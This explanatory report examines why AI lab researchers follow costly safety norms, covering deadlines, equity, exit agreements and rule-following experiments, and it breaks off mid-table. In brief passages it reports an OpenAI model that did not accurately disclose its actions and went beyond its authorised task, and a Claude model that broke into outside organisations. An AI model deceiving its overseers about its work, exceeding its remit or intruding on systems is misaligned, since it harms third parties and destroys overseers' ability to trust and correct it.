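# Why AI Researchers Follow Safety Norms That Cost Them, and How Far This Can Be Relied On

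## What safety norms ask of AI researchers

AI safety norms are rules and shared expectations, written or unwritten, about how to do AI work without causing harm. They apply mainly to two groups. Researchers and engineers at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), train and test those models and build safeguards for them. University researchers study similar systems, usually with much less computing power, and publish their findings. People in either group can lose time, credit or money by following a norm, and occasionally a job. Some follow the norms anyway, and a lab that knows why its staff do so has some idea of when they will stop.

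At the labs, many of the written norms are in a safety framework, a company's published rules for testing its models and for what must happen when they become dangerous. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Such frameworks began as voluntary documents, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's 2026 rewrite, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. At universities, the norms come more from conferences, journals and funders. Some norms are unwritten, such as telling the team when a result looks wrong.

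### Five kinds of norm

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gave an early list of what careful development involves. Developers test a system's safety and security while they build it and evaluate its social effects before release. They must also be willing to delay release or abandon a project that doesn't meet a high standard. Security rules for staff and the reporting of problems belong with these norms, making roughly five kinds in all.

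The most familiar safety norm is testing models before release. Researchers who follow it have to look hard for results that could stop a launch their colleagues have worked towards for months. OpenAI, for example, had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that Jain also described a trade-off, in which a model that stays strictly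 within scope may give up too easily when a task gets hard.

Security rules require less of researchers at a time, but more often. They mainly protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. On the page where it logs changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) still lists the controls it planned in October 2024. Under that plan, an employee who wants access to the weights must confirm the request on a hardware device, justify it and get another employee's approval. The access is temporary and comes with as few permissions as possible. These steps don't take long, but an engineer in a hurry has to repeat them often.

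Researchers may also have to withhold a method, a result or a whole model because someone could do harm with it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could catch up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" that followed from holding models back. For a single researcher, the equivalent is leaving a finding unpublished.

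KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes an example of reporting. Anthropic's staff went back through 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had broken into three outside organisations, which the company disclosed on 30 July 2026. People who report something like this are often reporting on their own work or a close colleague's.

The last kind of norm concerns refusing or stopping work. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In November 2026 it postponed the early training of its next model until January, and used the six weeks to move technical staff onto safety and security projects. Amodei, its chief executive, called this a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. An engineer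 who refuses an assignment alone is in a much weaker position than a chief executive who delays training.

Nearly all of these cases reached the public as company decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is the company's own account of what it gave up. This report needs to explain the choices of individual employees, and what any one of them gave up is much harder to find out.

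### Complying, doing more, speaking up and leaving

Complying means following a set procedure. Anthropic's early policy called for a round of tests every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. It reported the lapse and lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. Anyone could confirm the breach by checking the dates. Managers can check this kind of compliance, so they can reward it or punish failures to comply.

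Doing more than the procedure requires is harder to see. Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of many attempts. A model tested without them can look less capable than it is. Anthropic counted this as a shortfall, but testers largely decide how hard to push, so a tester can finish on time, file the report and still have learned little. Companies can also exceed their own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold at which the company's policy required a written case about the model's risks. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it found it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

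Motives start to matter here because a penalty for skipping a test gives nobody a reason to run an especially good one. In *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* (2025), the legal scholar Yuval Feldman describes three advantages that researchers ascribe to people who comply from inner conviction: they need less monitoring, their compliance holds up better, and they more often go beyond what the rule requires. Feldman is writing about citizens and the law, however, and doubts that inner motivation reliably predicts compliance.

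Speaking up means telling someone that a colleague skipped a step, or that a result is worse than the summary makes it look. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its internal policy for reporting breaches and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Staying silent is safe, because no audit detects a concern that an employee never raised, but speaking up risks retaliation. Retaliation is any punishment for raising a concern, from dismissal to being passed over for good projects.

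Resigning differs from the other three acts. Hardly any procedure requires it, and nobody gets into trouble for staying. A person who leaves makes a large and immediate sacrifice, and someone else will probably continue the work. The person may hope to change the company's course, or may simply not want to be part of it. Evidence about one of these four acts is therefore a poor guide to the others. For example, everyone at a lab may file test reports on time even though nobody there would dare to say that the tests are bad.

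### Why the individual's interest and the public's diverge

In a hypothetical case, a test takes 24 hours of a researcher's own time. It lowers by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a fault that would waste an hour for each of a million users. The expected saving is 1,000 hours, about forty times the time spent on the test. But the researcher is certain to lose all 24 hours and, as one of the million users, can expect to get back only about four seconds. Most likely there is no fault to find, and then nobody will ever know whether the test was worth doing.

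Economists call a harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake defect. A brake failure endangers pedestrians and other drivers, who did not buy the car and so cannot punish its maker by shopping elsewhere. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harms. With AI, even the buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is.

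Competition makes safety norms harder to follow. When being first to market is profitable, a careful company loses ground to a careless one. This creates a collective action problem, in which every company may cut corners although each would prefer that none did. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short companion to the paper by Askell and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example involving a company's engineers. They have not yet properly evaluated how an image recognition model performs in the real world, but the company fears that a competitor will get there first and releases it anyway, so its schedule conflicts with the engineers' norm of evaluating a model before release.

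Anthropic says it rewrote its framework in 2026 because of the same problem. It fears that if a careful developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it adds that this has not yet happened. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Even after that rewrite, Anthropic went ahead with the six-week delay of November 2026 without waiting for anyone else to match it. So the problem makes restraint that puts a developer at a disadvantage less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

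*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes stricter standards of evidence for safety claims, including replication by people who are trying to prove the claim wrong. A lab that adopted these standards alone would fall behind those that did not. If conferences and journals required them of every author, labs could no longer get ahead by skipping them, because their papers would be rejected. The same paper warns that the extra work could shut out researchers with few resources. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), which is about scientists' use of AI tools rather than safety work, likewise concludes that voluntary norms fail where individual incentives run against them, and that some institutions can comply far more easily than others.

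In the argument about companies, Askell and colleagues concede that the first mover's advantage may be weak or absent in AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's spending and mistakes. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, which they don't believe, to see how bad things could get. The argument also doesn't transfer directly to employees, because their incentives differ from the company's. A lab may lose customers or face a lawsuit after an accident, so it has some reason to want the test done. The researcher who skips the test may have moved to another project by then, and in the meantime deadline pressure and equity (a share in the company's ownership) can both favour speed.

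### A simple decision rule

If people were moved only by self-interest in this narrow sense, they would skip the 24-hour test whenever they could. But other things also influence them. An intrinsic motive is a reason to comply that does not depend on reward, penalty or being seen, such as respect for the rule or concern about harm. An expressive motive is the wish to show oneself or others what one stands for, whether or not the act changes the outcome. An extrinsic incentive is a reward or penalty that someone else attaches to compliance.

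The boundaries of "intrinsic" motivation are not sharp. Feldman notes that psychologists often reserve the term for things people do for their own sake, out of enjoyment or for personal growth. Believing that a rule is fair might not qualify under that definition, because the belief concerns the people who made the rule, not the activity itself. Legal scholars do count fairness, legitimacy and morality as intrinsic, and their wider definition is the useful one here because few people document safety tests for enjoyment. Feldman's practical criterion is whether people comply when nobody is monitoring them.

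The following rule is an illustration of how such motives might combine. A person complies if

R + S + E + H + (q × F) ≥ C

Each term except q is the number of hours of their own time that the researcher would give up for that reason alone.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| R | Respect for the rule: willingness to follow it because it is the rule | 6 |
| S | Colleagues' approval: what it is worth to do as they do and as they think right | 8 |
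| E | Expressive value: what it is worth to act as the person one wants to be | 3 |
| H | Concern for the harm averted: how much the possible harm to others weighs with this person | 2 |
| q | Chance of being caught after skipping the test | 0, then 1 in 5 |
| F | Penalty if caught | 40 |
| C | Personal cost: the time, credit, pay or standing that compliance takes | 24 |

With no audit, the four motives add up to 6 + 8 + 3 + 2 = 19 hours, which is less than 24, so the researcher skips the test. If the lab introduces an audit that catches one skipped test in five, with a penalty worth 40 hours, the threat adds 40 ÷ 5 = 8 hours. The total rises to 27, and the researcher runs the test. The audit only has to make up the 5-hour shortfall, so a one-in-eight chance of detection would be just enough.

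These numbers are invented, and later sections cover how each term behaves in practice. The terms draw on Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025). *Why people follow rules* explains rule-following by respect for rules, extrinsic incentives, social expectations (what people believe others do and approve of) and social preferences (here, concern for how an act affects others). It tested this framework in online experiments with 14,034 English-speaking participants, a general sample rather than one of AI researchers. This report adds the expressive term and the assumption that the terms can be summed.

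That assumption is weak. Under it, a one-in-five chance of losing 40 hours counts the same as a four-in-five chance of losing 10, because the expected loss is 8 hours in both cases. But Feldman cites work by Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues in which frequent inspections with small fines were more effective than rare inspections with large fines, even though the two policies were economically equivalent. The sum also holds only if the audit leaves the first four terms unchanged, but checks and penalties can weaken existing motives, an effect known as crowding out.

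A more basic doubt is whether researchers make this comparison at all. Hoeft et al. (2025) suggest that when little is at stake, a legal norm simplifies a decision instead of adding one more thing to weigh. They draw on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that a rule is partly a reason to stop weighing the ordinary reasons for and against. A researcher who treats the safety test as part of the job never compares 19 with 24. Comparing the two numbers better describes how someone decides once they have started to wonder whether the test is worth the trouble.

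## Deadlines, career credit and equity as costs of compliance

In the worked example, compliance took a fixed 24 hours. In practice the burden varies, and the same test is much more disruptive in the week before a launch than in a quiet month. Researchers may also give up more than time, such as a paper or a manager's goodwill, and at least one employee put most of his family's wealth at risk.

### A limited budget for compliance

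One influential account of how time affects compliance comes from computer security in ordinary companies. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the burdens and benefits of compliance for themselves and, as they saw it, for the organisation. They considered burdens they expected as well as those they had already experienced. *The Compliance Budget* concludes that each employee has a "compliance budget", a limit on the effort they will put up with for security. *Confident yet Concerned* (2026), a study of computing students' attitudes to cybersecurity, restates the idea: employees become less willing to comply as their employer adds policies, and those who reach their limit refuse or find a way round.

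Angela Sasse's slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, list several burdens of compliance: physical and mental effort, delay to the main task, the difficulty of restarting after an interruption, and the risk to one's own productivity. The perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and it builds up across tasks. In one example, logging in takes 30 minutes a day and updating passwords takes two hours a month, for a total of 12 hours in a month of 20 working days. Some staff respond by using "mouse-jigglers", gadgets that keep the cursor moving so that the screen never locks.

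This changes the decision rule, which considers each test separately and assumes the researcher is equally willing every time. Suppose instead that the 19 hours of goodwill in the example have to last a month, and that the lab asks for five safety steps of four hours each. The researcher completes four of them, has three hours of goodwill left and skips the fifth. If the fifth is the most important, the lab misses it only because it asked for that step last. So a lab might get more safety work from its staff by dropping a pointless form that uses up their goodwill.

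Seventeen interviews is a small sample, but the same research group later did a larger study. *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) drew on 126 interviews at a major energy company and a survey with 1,256 responses. Half of the employees had shared passwords to give colleagues quick access, because getting permissions changed "would take ages", and 53% had carried sensitive data on their own unencrypted USB drives.

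One scenario in the survey resembles a safety check just before a launch. A team has to share a large number of files before a deadline, but some members lack permission to open them, and arranging access takes about a week. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to everyone in the group, even though the people who chose it rated the severity of the breach at four out of five. In their comments, most respondents described the consequences of missing the deadline as definite and severe, and the security risk as only a possibility. The researcher with the 24-hour test also has to weigh a certain loss against a fault that probably isn't there.

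Managers often went along with the workarounds. Kirlappos and colleagues argue that companies set high targets for both productivity and security, reward staff for productivity, and leave them to resolve the conflict. They mention a company that threatened instant dismissal for breaking any of its main security rules, but would have had to dismiss half its workforce every month if it had enforced this.

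These studies rely on self-reports from office workers, and security was a side task for nearly all of them. Engineers who train models are in much the same position when they must also document data or justify each request for access to the weights. The comparison doesn't fit full-time safety testers, whose main task is testing and who are limited by the time the company allows.

### Shorter safety testing at OpenAI

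In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) describes a cut from months to days. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that testers had up to six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. With o3, which OpenAI was about to release, they might get less than a week. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

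Staff had described something similar a year earlier, when OpenAI reportedly sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before the safety team had run its tests. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, also cites a complaint from the 2025 reports that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models, not the versions it released.

OpenAI replied that it had shortened the process by automating some of the tests, and that it had tested its models and reduced their catastrophic risks. This answer is partly reasonable, because automation can make a test so quick and easy that nobody is tempted to skip it. But automation works best for problems that someone has already thought to test for. If testers found GPT-4's dangerous capabilities by following up odd results for two months, a week of automated checks could easily have missed them.

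A short deadline also changes what a tester has to give up to comply. A tester who thinks a week is too short can work nights, or can ask for the launch to be delayed and lose standing with everyone who has been working towards it. Asking for a delay is probably harder, but working longer or more carefully can't replace it.

The people who described the cuts were anonymous and had an interest in getting more time. Their account covers only one company in 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results, so the company does not always put a launch date ahead of test results.

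### What earns credit

Labs decide promotions in private, so most claims about career credit are inferred from incentives. Researchers seeking promotion need results to show, such as a released model or an improved score. Safety testing delays a colleague's launch if it finds a fault, and otherwise leaves little to show for the work. Published papers help because future employers can read them. Project assignments may matter even more to ambitious researchers, since working on the next big model brings computing power and attention from senior people.

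It doesn't follow that safety work always counts for less. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The papers were very unevenly spread across topics:

| Topic | Papers out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
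| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reasons internally) | 19 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Model organisms (deliberately built examples of deception and similar behaviour) | 1 |
| Controlling AI systems that may not share their developer's aims | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues consider three reasons for a company to fund safety research: it improves the company's reputation, helps it meet regulations, or makes its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, so someone who works on it can claim credit for both safety and the product. Interpretability has an advantage for university researchers, at least, because it lends itself to papers and does not require the largest models. Running the same pre-release test repeatedly earns a researcher neither credit for the product nor a paper.

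This evidence covers what companies published up to mid-2024, not whom they promoted. It also misses safety work that a company keeps to itself, perhaps because a competitor or an attacker could use it. Whether the researchers who did that work withheld it to follow a safety norm or to obey a commercial decision, they have no paper to show a future employer.

Company values could have the opposite effect. All three labs were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis because the effect on research priorities was unclear. In a lab where senior people care about safety, good safety work may earn respect even if the market would not reward it. Managers can also change which work the company values. When Anthropic delayed training in November 2026 and moved technical staff onto safety and security, it made those projects a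 priority for its engineers for at least six weeks.

A researcher's standing matters most when they want to object. Gladstone AI, a company that wrote a report on AI risks for the US State Department, consulted more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024), Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said that many who raised concerns privately were weighing the influence over important later decisions that they expected to lose by going public.

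Harris did not name the people he was speaking for, so it is hard to say how common the worry was. It makes sense, though, and it complicates the decision rule. An employee who cares a great deal about harm may stay quiet now to keep influence over later decisions. Wanting to prevent harm is then a reason both to speak up and to stay quiet, so caring more about it doesn't necessarily make an employee more likely to speak up. The worry may also be a comfortable excuse, since an employee can always put off using that influence.

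### Shares that staff cannot yet sell

Frontier labs pay employees partly in equity, which ties their wealth to the company's valuation. Employees usually earn a grant of shares in instalments over several years, a process called vesting, and those who leave early give up the remaining instalments. They own their vested shares but may not be able to sell them.

Private company shares have no public market, so staff mostly wait for the company or its investors to offer to buy some. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 offer in which Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each. When a company goes public, existing shareholders typically agree not to sell during a lock-up period, often three to six months. Sales after the lock-up are still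 subject to securities rules and the company's insider trading policy, according to model prospectus wording from the law firm Cooley.

Researchers who leave a lab may still have a financial stake in it. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months there, with about $700,000 in shares that he cannot sell until the company has gone public and the lock-up has ended. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, quotes him calling the shares a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Ho still said publicly that the frontier labs were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell when they could, though he suspected that most of them did not dwell on the question. A large locked-up holding therefore does not guarantee a former employee's silence, but Ho was criticising the price of the shares, not the safety of the models.

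Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026, at $83 a share, weakened its employees' financial tie to the company but did not end it. Under the terms reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first results. The timetable in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* suggests that these will be the annual results for 2026. After that, most staff must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60.

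If the share price stays constant, an employee with $10 million in shares can sell $1 million at once and $3.5 million after the results, and must sell the remaining $5.5 million through a plan. After the first sale, a 5% fall in the share price would cost the employee $450,000. If publishing a bad test result would cause such a fall, everyone who helps write up the result has a financial interest in the wording.

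The same shares also give the employee a reason to run the test, because a public accident could hurt the price far more than a delayed launch. Equity may therefore encourage people to find faults but make them less willing to publicise them. Under the trading plans, an employee who sees an alarming result cannot quickly sell before the public hears of it, and so remains exposed to any fall in the price. According to Mint, the plans should also let executives talk more openly with staff about sensitive matters, which would help if those matters included safety problems.

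It is doubtful that any of this weighs heavily on a single test. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed about 17% above the offer price, or roughly $97. That is a 13% fall in one day, much more than the 5% in the example. Few researchers can believe that their own test will noticeably move the price. A general wish for the company to do well is probably a more common motive than a calculation about shares.

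### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars. Companies more commonly offer departing employees extra severance pay for signing, but OpenAI was threatening to take back pay they had already earned.

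Vox, where Piper worked, then found two cases in leaked documents where the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk losing a large sum. Former employees who asked for more time to get legal advice met considerable resistance.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign. AIWI puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Kokotajlo gave the percentage in an online discussion and confirmed that the net worth figure included the equity. On those figures, the family had about $350,000 in other assets. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he didn't yet know what he would want to say and was a little scared of media attention. He wasn't sure the sacrifice had been worth it, but told readers not to worry because "we are doing fine".

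OpenAI backed down within days of the first report. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a statement by Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Altman said the clause should never have been in the documents and he had not known about it. The leaked papers made his claim not to have known harder to believe, because Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed documents containing such provisions.

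The company later promised never to cancel vested equity, and to release former staff from non-disparagement agreements unless these bound both sides. It is less clear how many people the release reached. AIWI repeats an estimate that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, of whom only five have publicly confirmed their release. That is weak evidence that the others remain bound, since people who were released had no particular reason to announce it.

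Altman's account implies that Kokotajlo did not lose the shares, and AIWI likewise describes the $2 million as money he risked. But he made his decision before OpenAI changed its policy, when he expected to lose the money, so his choice still shows how much he was willing to give up. He later signed the Right to Warn letter with other current and former lab employees.

It is harder to tell how much the people who signed the exit agreement cared about safety, because they had little time to decide and might have lost most of what they owned by refusing. The threat may have kept some of them quiet even though OpenAI never cancelled anyone's shares, so a count of actual punishments would miss its effect.

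### Whether well-paid staff can better afford to comply

One objection is that AI researchers are rich and sought after, so they should find it easier than most workers to do the right thing. A warehouse worker who loses a job after a safety complaint may be unable to pay the rent. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees (96%) hold shares worth more than $1 million, and that nearly 600 hold more than $100 million. Ho had already started a company when he announced he was leaving OpenAI, and interest in it soon kept him busy. Kokotajlo's family was fine on the money it had left.

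Wealth makes it easier for employees to leave, but mainly when the money is already in the bank. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* points out that the estimates describe the value of shares, not cash, and that nobody outside the company knows how many employees used the first chance to sell. Selling shares makes it easier to leave, while unvested shares give employees a reason to stay, especially if the grant is large. Andrew Benson, who commented on the flotation for CNN, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could be giving up. But turnover could also be low because people like their work or believe in the company's mission, so it doesn't show that unvested shares are what keeps them there.

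The people with the most spare money do not always have the most authority. Benson estimated that an employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 could end up with much more money than a senior colleague who joined in 2026. Anthropic's seven founders have the largest say in whether to stop a launch, and Financial Express reports that they cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year. They may already have enough money for this not to matter, but on paper their finances are more closely tied to the share price than those of their engineers.

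Some employees want the money so they can give it away. Anthropic will match donations of vested shares three to one for staff hired before 17 May 2024, on up to half of their holding, so a pledge of $1 million in shares brings another $3 million. Employees who hope to donate their shares can feel that losing them would do harm, even if they don't need the money themselves. A reader asked Kokotajlo whether his freedom to speak was worth more than the good he could have done with the money. Another reader replied that it was, because a person bound to silence about a major lab should not hold a leading position in AI safety.

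Wealth is most useful to a researcher who is thinking of resigning, as several did in 2026. It is much less useful to a tester who has five days left before a launch, because it doesn't give them more time and they still have to ask colleagues for a delay.

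## Respect for rules and the example of colleagues

A tester who is short of time and expects no audit may still run a safety test, either because the rule requires it or because everyone else on the team runs theirs. These reasons are hard to tell apart in an AI lab, where the tester may also worry about harm and their reputation. Gächter and colleagues separated them with a task that removed most of the usual reasons to obey a rule.

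### A rule with no purpose

Participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They started with 20 money units, worth $1, and lost one unit every second until they finished. They knew that they could pass the light at any time and would earn most by hurrying. But the instructions also stated a rule to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds. People who waited typically earned 35 cents and people who jumped the light earned 85 cents, according to the supplement to Gächter and colleagues' paper. Participants were anonymous, and jumping the light harmed nobody and carried no penalty.

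In the basic task, participants earned more by jumping the light, and doing so cost nobody else any money. Two of the framework's four motives, extrinsic incentives and social preferences, therefore gave them no reason to wait. Only social expectations and respect for the rule, which here means obeying it regardless of what other people do or think, could explain why anyone waited. The framework has no separate category for expressive motives, so someone who waited in order to feel like a law-abiding person would count as respecting the rule.

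Of the participants who went straight from the instructions to the task, 70% waited. Among those who first had to answer questions about how much they would earn by waiting and by jumping the light, 58% waited. In a more abstract version, which replaced the traffic light with a grey area and a cross, 60% waited, and the share was the same in a session with students in a university laboratory. In a later repeat of the traffic light task, 55% waited.

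The questions about pay may have lowered obedience by correcting misunderstandings, since some people who waited might not have realised what waiting cost them. The questions may also have led some people to weigh the cost when they would otherwise have followed the rule without thinking, which would fit Joseph Raz's view that a rule is partly a reason to stop weighing. An engineer in the week before a launch is already well aware of the downsides of a delay, so the figures from people who had answered the questions are the better starting point for a lab.

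In 2021 Gächter and colleagues repeated the task with 381 people from the same online platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, and only 25% obeyed. They doubt that the data are valid, because 60% of the participants seemed to be hiding their location and 40% said they had done a similar task before. That is a good reason to distrust the number, but the rate was still only 32% among those who said they were new to the task. Later studies on other platforms have mostly found rates between 50% and 65%, so the 2021 result looks like an exception, though these rates do depend on who takes part.

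### What others do and what they approve of

To find out what people expect of one another, Gächter and colleagues described the task to a new group and paid them for accurate guesses. The median guess was that 60% of participants would wait, which was about right. Nine in ten thought most people would consider jumping the light inappropriate. So even a rule with no purpose created a shared expectation that people should follow it.

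Other participants then said what they would do in five scenarios, which ranged from almost nobody else obeying (0–20%) to almost everybody (81–100%). One scenario matched what earlier participants had really done, and the answer to that one determined the person's pay. When few others obeyed, 28.5% chose to wait. When most others obeyed, 56% did. The averages conceal very different people:

| Response to the five scenarios | Share of participants |
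|---|---|
| Obeyed in all five | 20% |
| Obeyed once enough others did | 31% |
| Broke the rule in all five | 34% |
| No consistent pattern | 15% |

A separate group answered the same kind of question about how many others disapproved of jumping the light. Their obedience rose from 35% to 56% as disapproval became more common, and 19% obeyed throughout. With a later repeat included, 22–23% obeyed in every scenario they saw. Gächter and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on respect for the rule. But nobody answered both sets of questions, so the share who would obey whatever others did or thought could be smaller.

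The next experiment tested the effect of seeing others break the rule, which is more vivid than reading about it in a scenario. Participants did the task alone and then repeated it, most of them alongside one to six other circles that replayed the moves of real earlier participants. Of those who repeated it alone, 77% waited. A single rule-breaker among several peers reduced obedience by about 8 percentage points. When all six peers jumped the light, 55% of participants still waited. That figure includes both people who had answered the questions about pay and people who had not. Among those who had, obedience never fell below 40%.

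Good examples had much less effect. When every visible peer waited, obedience rose by at most a few percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. This is discouraging for a lab that hopes to improve testing by praising its most careful testers, although obedience had less room to rise because 77% were already obeying.

People who had watched others jump the light were also more likely to jump it later, when they were alone again. In a related experiment, about 42% of those who had seen six people break the rule thought breaking it was at least somewhat appropriate, compared with roughly 10% of those who had seen nobody break it. Yet at least 87% still approved of waiting. Similarly, everyone in a lab could continue to praise thorough testing but stop minding when a colleague cuts it short. A staff survey that measured only support for the testing policy would miss this change.

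Seeing one person break a rule also makes others less likely to follow it when the rule doesn't involve traffic lights or waiting. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) asked 7,033 people to move a circle up a forked path. One branch paid $1 and the other 50 cents, and the rule was to take the 50-cent branch. Each person first watched seven earlier participants. When all seven followed the rule, 60.2% of people did too, compared with 54.5% when one of the seven broke it.

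Bicchieri and colleagues found no significant difference between the damage done by a rule-breaker from a participant's own group and by an outsider, though they had expected the former to do more. They grouped people by which colours they saw in a photograph of a striped dress, and a pilot study confirmed that people favoured their own group when dividing money. By contrast, *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, which combines simulations with an experiment on 750 people, reports that serious breaches did more damage when the person who committed them was socially close. It is therefore unclear whether a tester's closest teammates matter more than people elsewhere in the company.

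### Harm to others and the threat of punishment

The last set of experiments added the two missing motives. Gächter and colleagues set aside $1 for the Red Cross on each participant's behalf and cancelled the donation if the participant jumped the light. Obedience rose from 55% to 61%. Waiting cost a participant roughly 50 cents, half of what the charity would receive, yet 39% still jumped the light. This suggests that a distant and impersonal harm may not sway many people who were not already inclined to obey, and the harm from a skipped safety test is often of that kind. The result doesn't show that people care little about hurting others, because a smaller donation to a large charity is a weak substitute for harm to a particular person.

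They then kept the donation and added a computer check that took away all the earnings of anyone caught jumping the light. A 10% chance of a check raised obedience by less than half a percentage point, while a 90% chance raised it by 16 points, to 78%.

The difference is roughly what you would predict from expected earnings. Someone who jumps the light for 85 cents with a 10% chance of being checked can expect 76.5 cents, still more than twice the 35 cents for waiting. With a 90% chance, the expected amount falls to 8.5 cents. In the example of the 24-hour test, a one-in-five audit was enough only because the researcher was already within five hours of complying. A rare check with a modest penalty will do little to sway people who are further from complying. Even with the 90% check, 22% of participants jumped the light, and penalties can also change people's existing motives.

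Gächter and colleagues conclude that respect for rules and social expectations account for most of the obedience they observed. The order of the experiments partly explains this. Those two motives were present from the start and produced 55% obedience, so harm and punishment could only affect the remaining 45%. The effects also depend on the amounts involved. For example, a $20 donation might have persuaded more people than a $1 donation. The University of Amsterdam suggests in its announcement of the study that organisations may do better to cultivate respect and shared values than to rely solely on deterrence. That may be right, but none of the experiments tried to cultivate either.

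### How far compliance could decay

If people obey partly because others do, each breach can lead to more breaches. The answers to the five scenarios allow a rough calculation of where this would end. Suppose that the members of a team always expect their colleagues to behave as they did in the previous round. Take 10% and 90% as the midpoints of the lowest and highest scenarios, and draw a straight line between the two results, 28.5% and 56%. The line rises by 27.5 points over a distance of 80, or about 0.344 points for each point of expected compliance. This gives

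next round's compliance = 25.1 + 0.344 × this round's compliance

A team that starts at 60% compliance falls to 45.7% in the next round, then to 40.8%, 39.1% and 38.5%. It settles near 38%, where expectations match behaviour. A team that starts at 10% rises to the same level. Compliance stays between zero and 100% because some people obey whatever the others do and some never obey.

The calculation assumes that everyone sees accurately what the whole team did, that disapproval plays no separate part, and that nobody joins, leaves or receives a penalty. It also assumes that people would act as they said they would in the scenarios. The result is sensitive to those answers. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, put the same kind of question to 977 Americans about a similar task, in which either another person or ChatGPT had chosen the rule. The same method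 gives quite different end points:

| Answers used | Obey when few others do | Obey when most others do | Compliance settles near |
|---|---|---|---|
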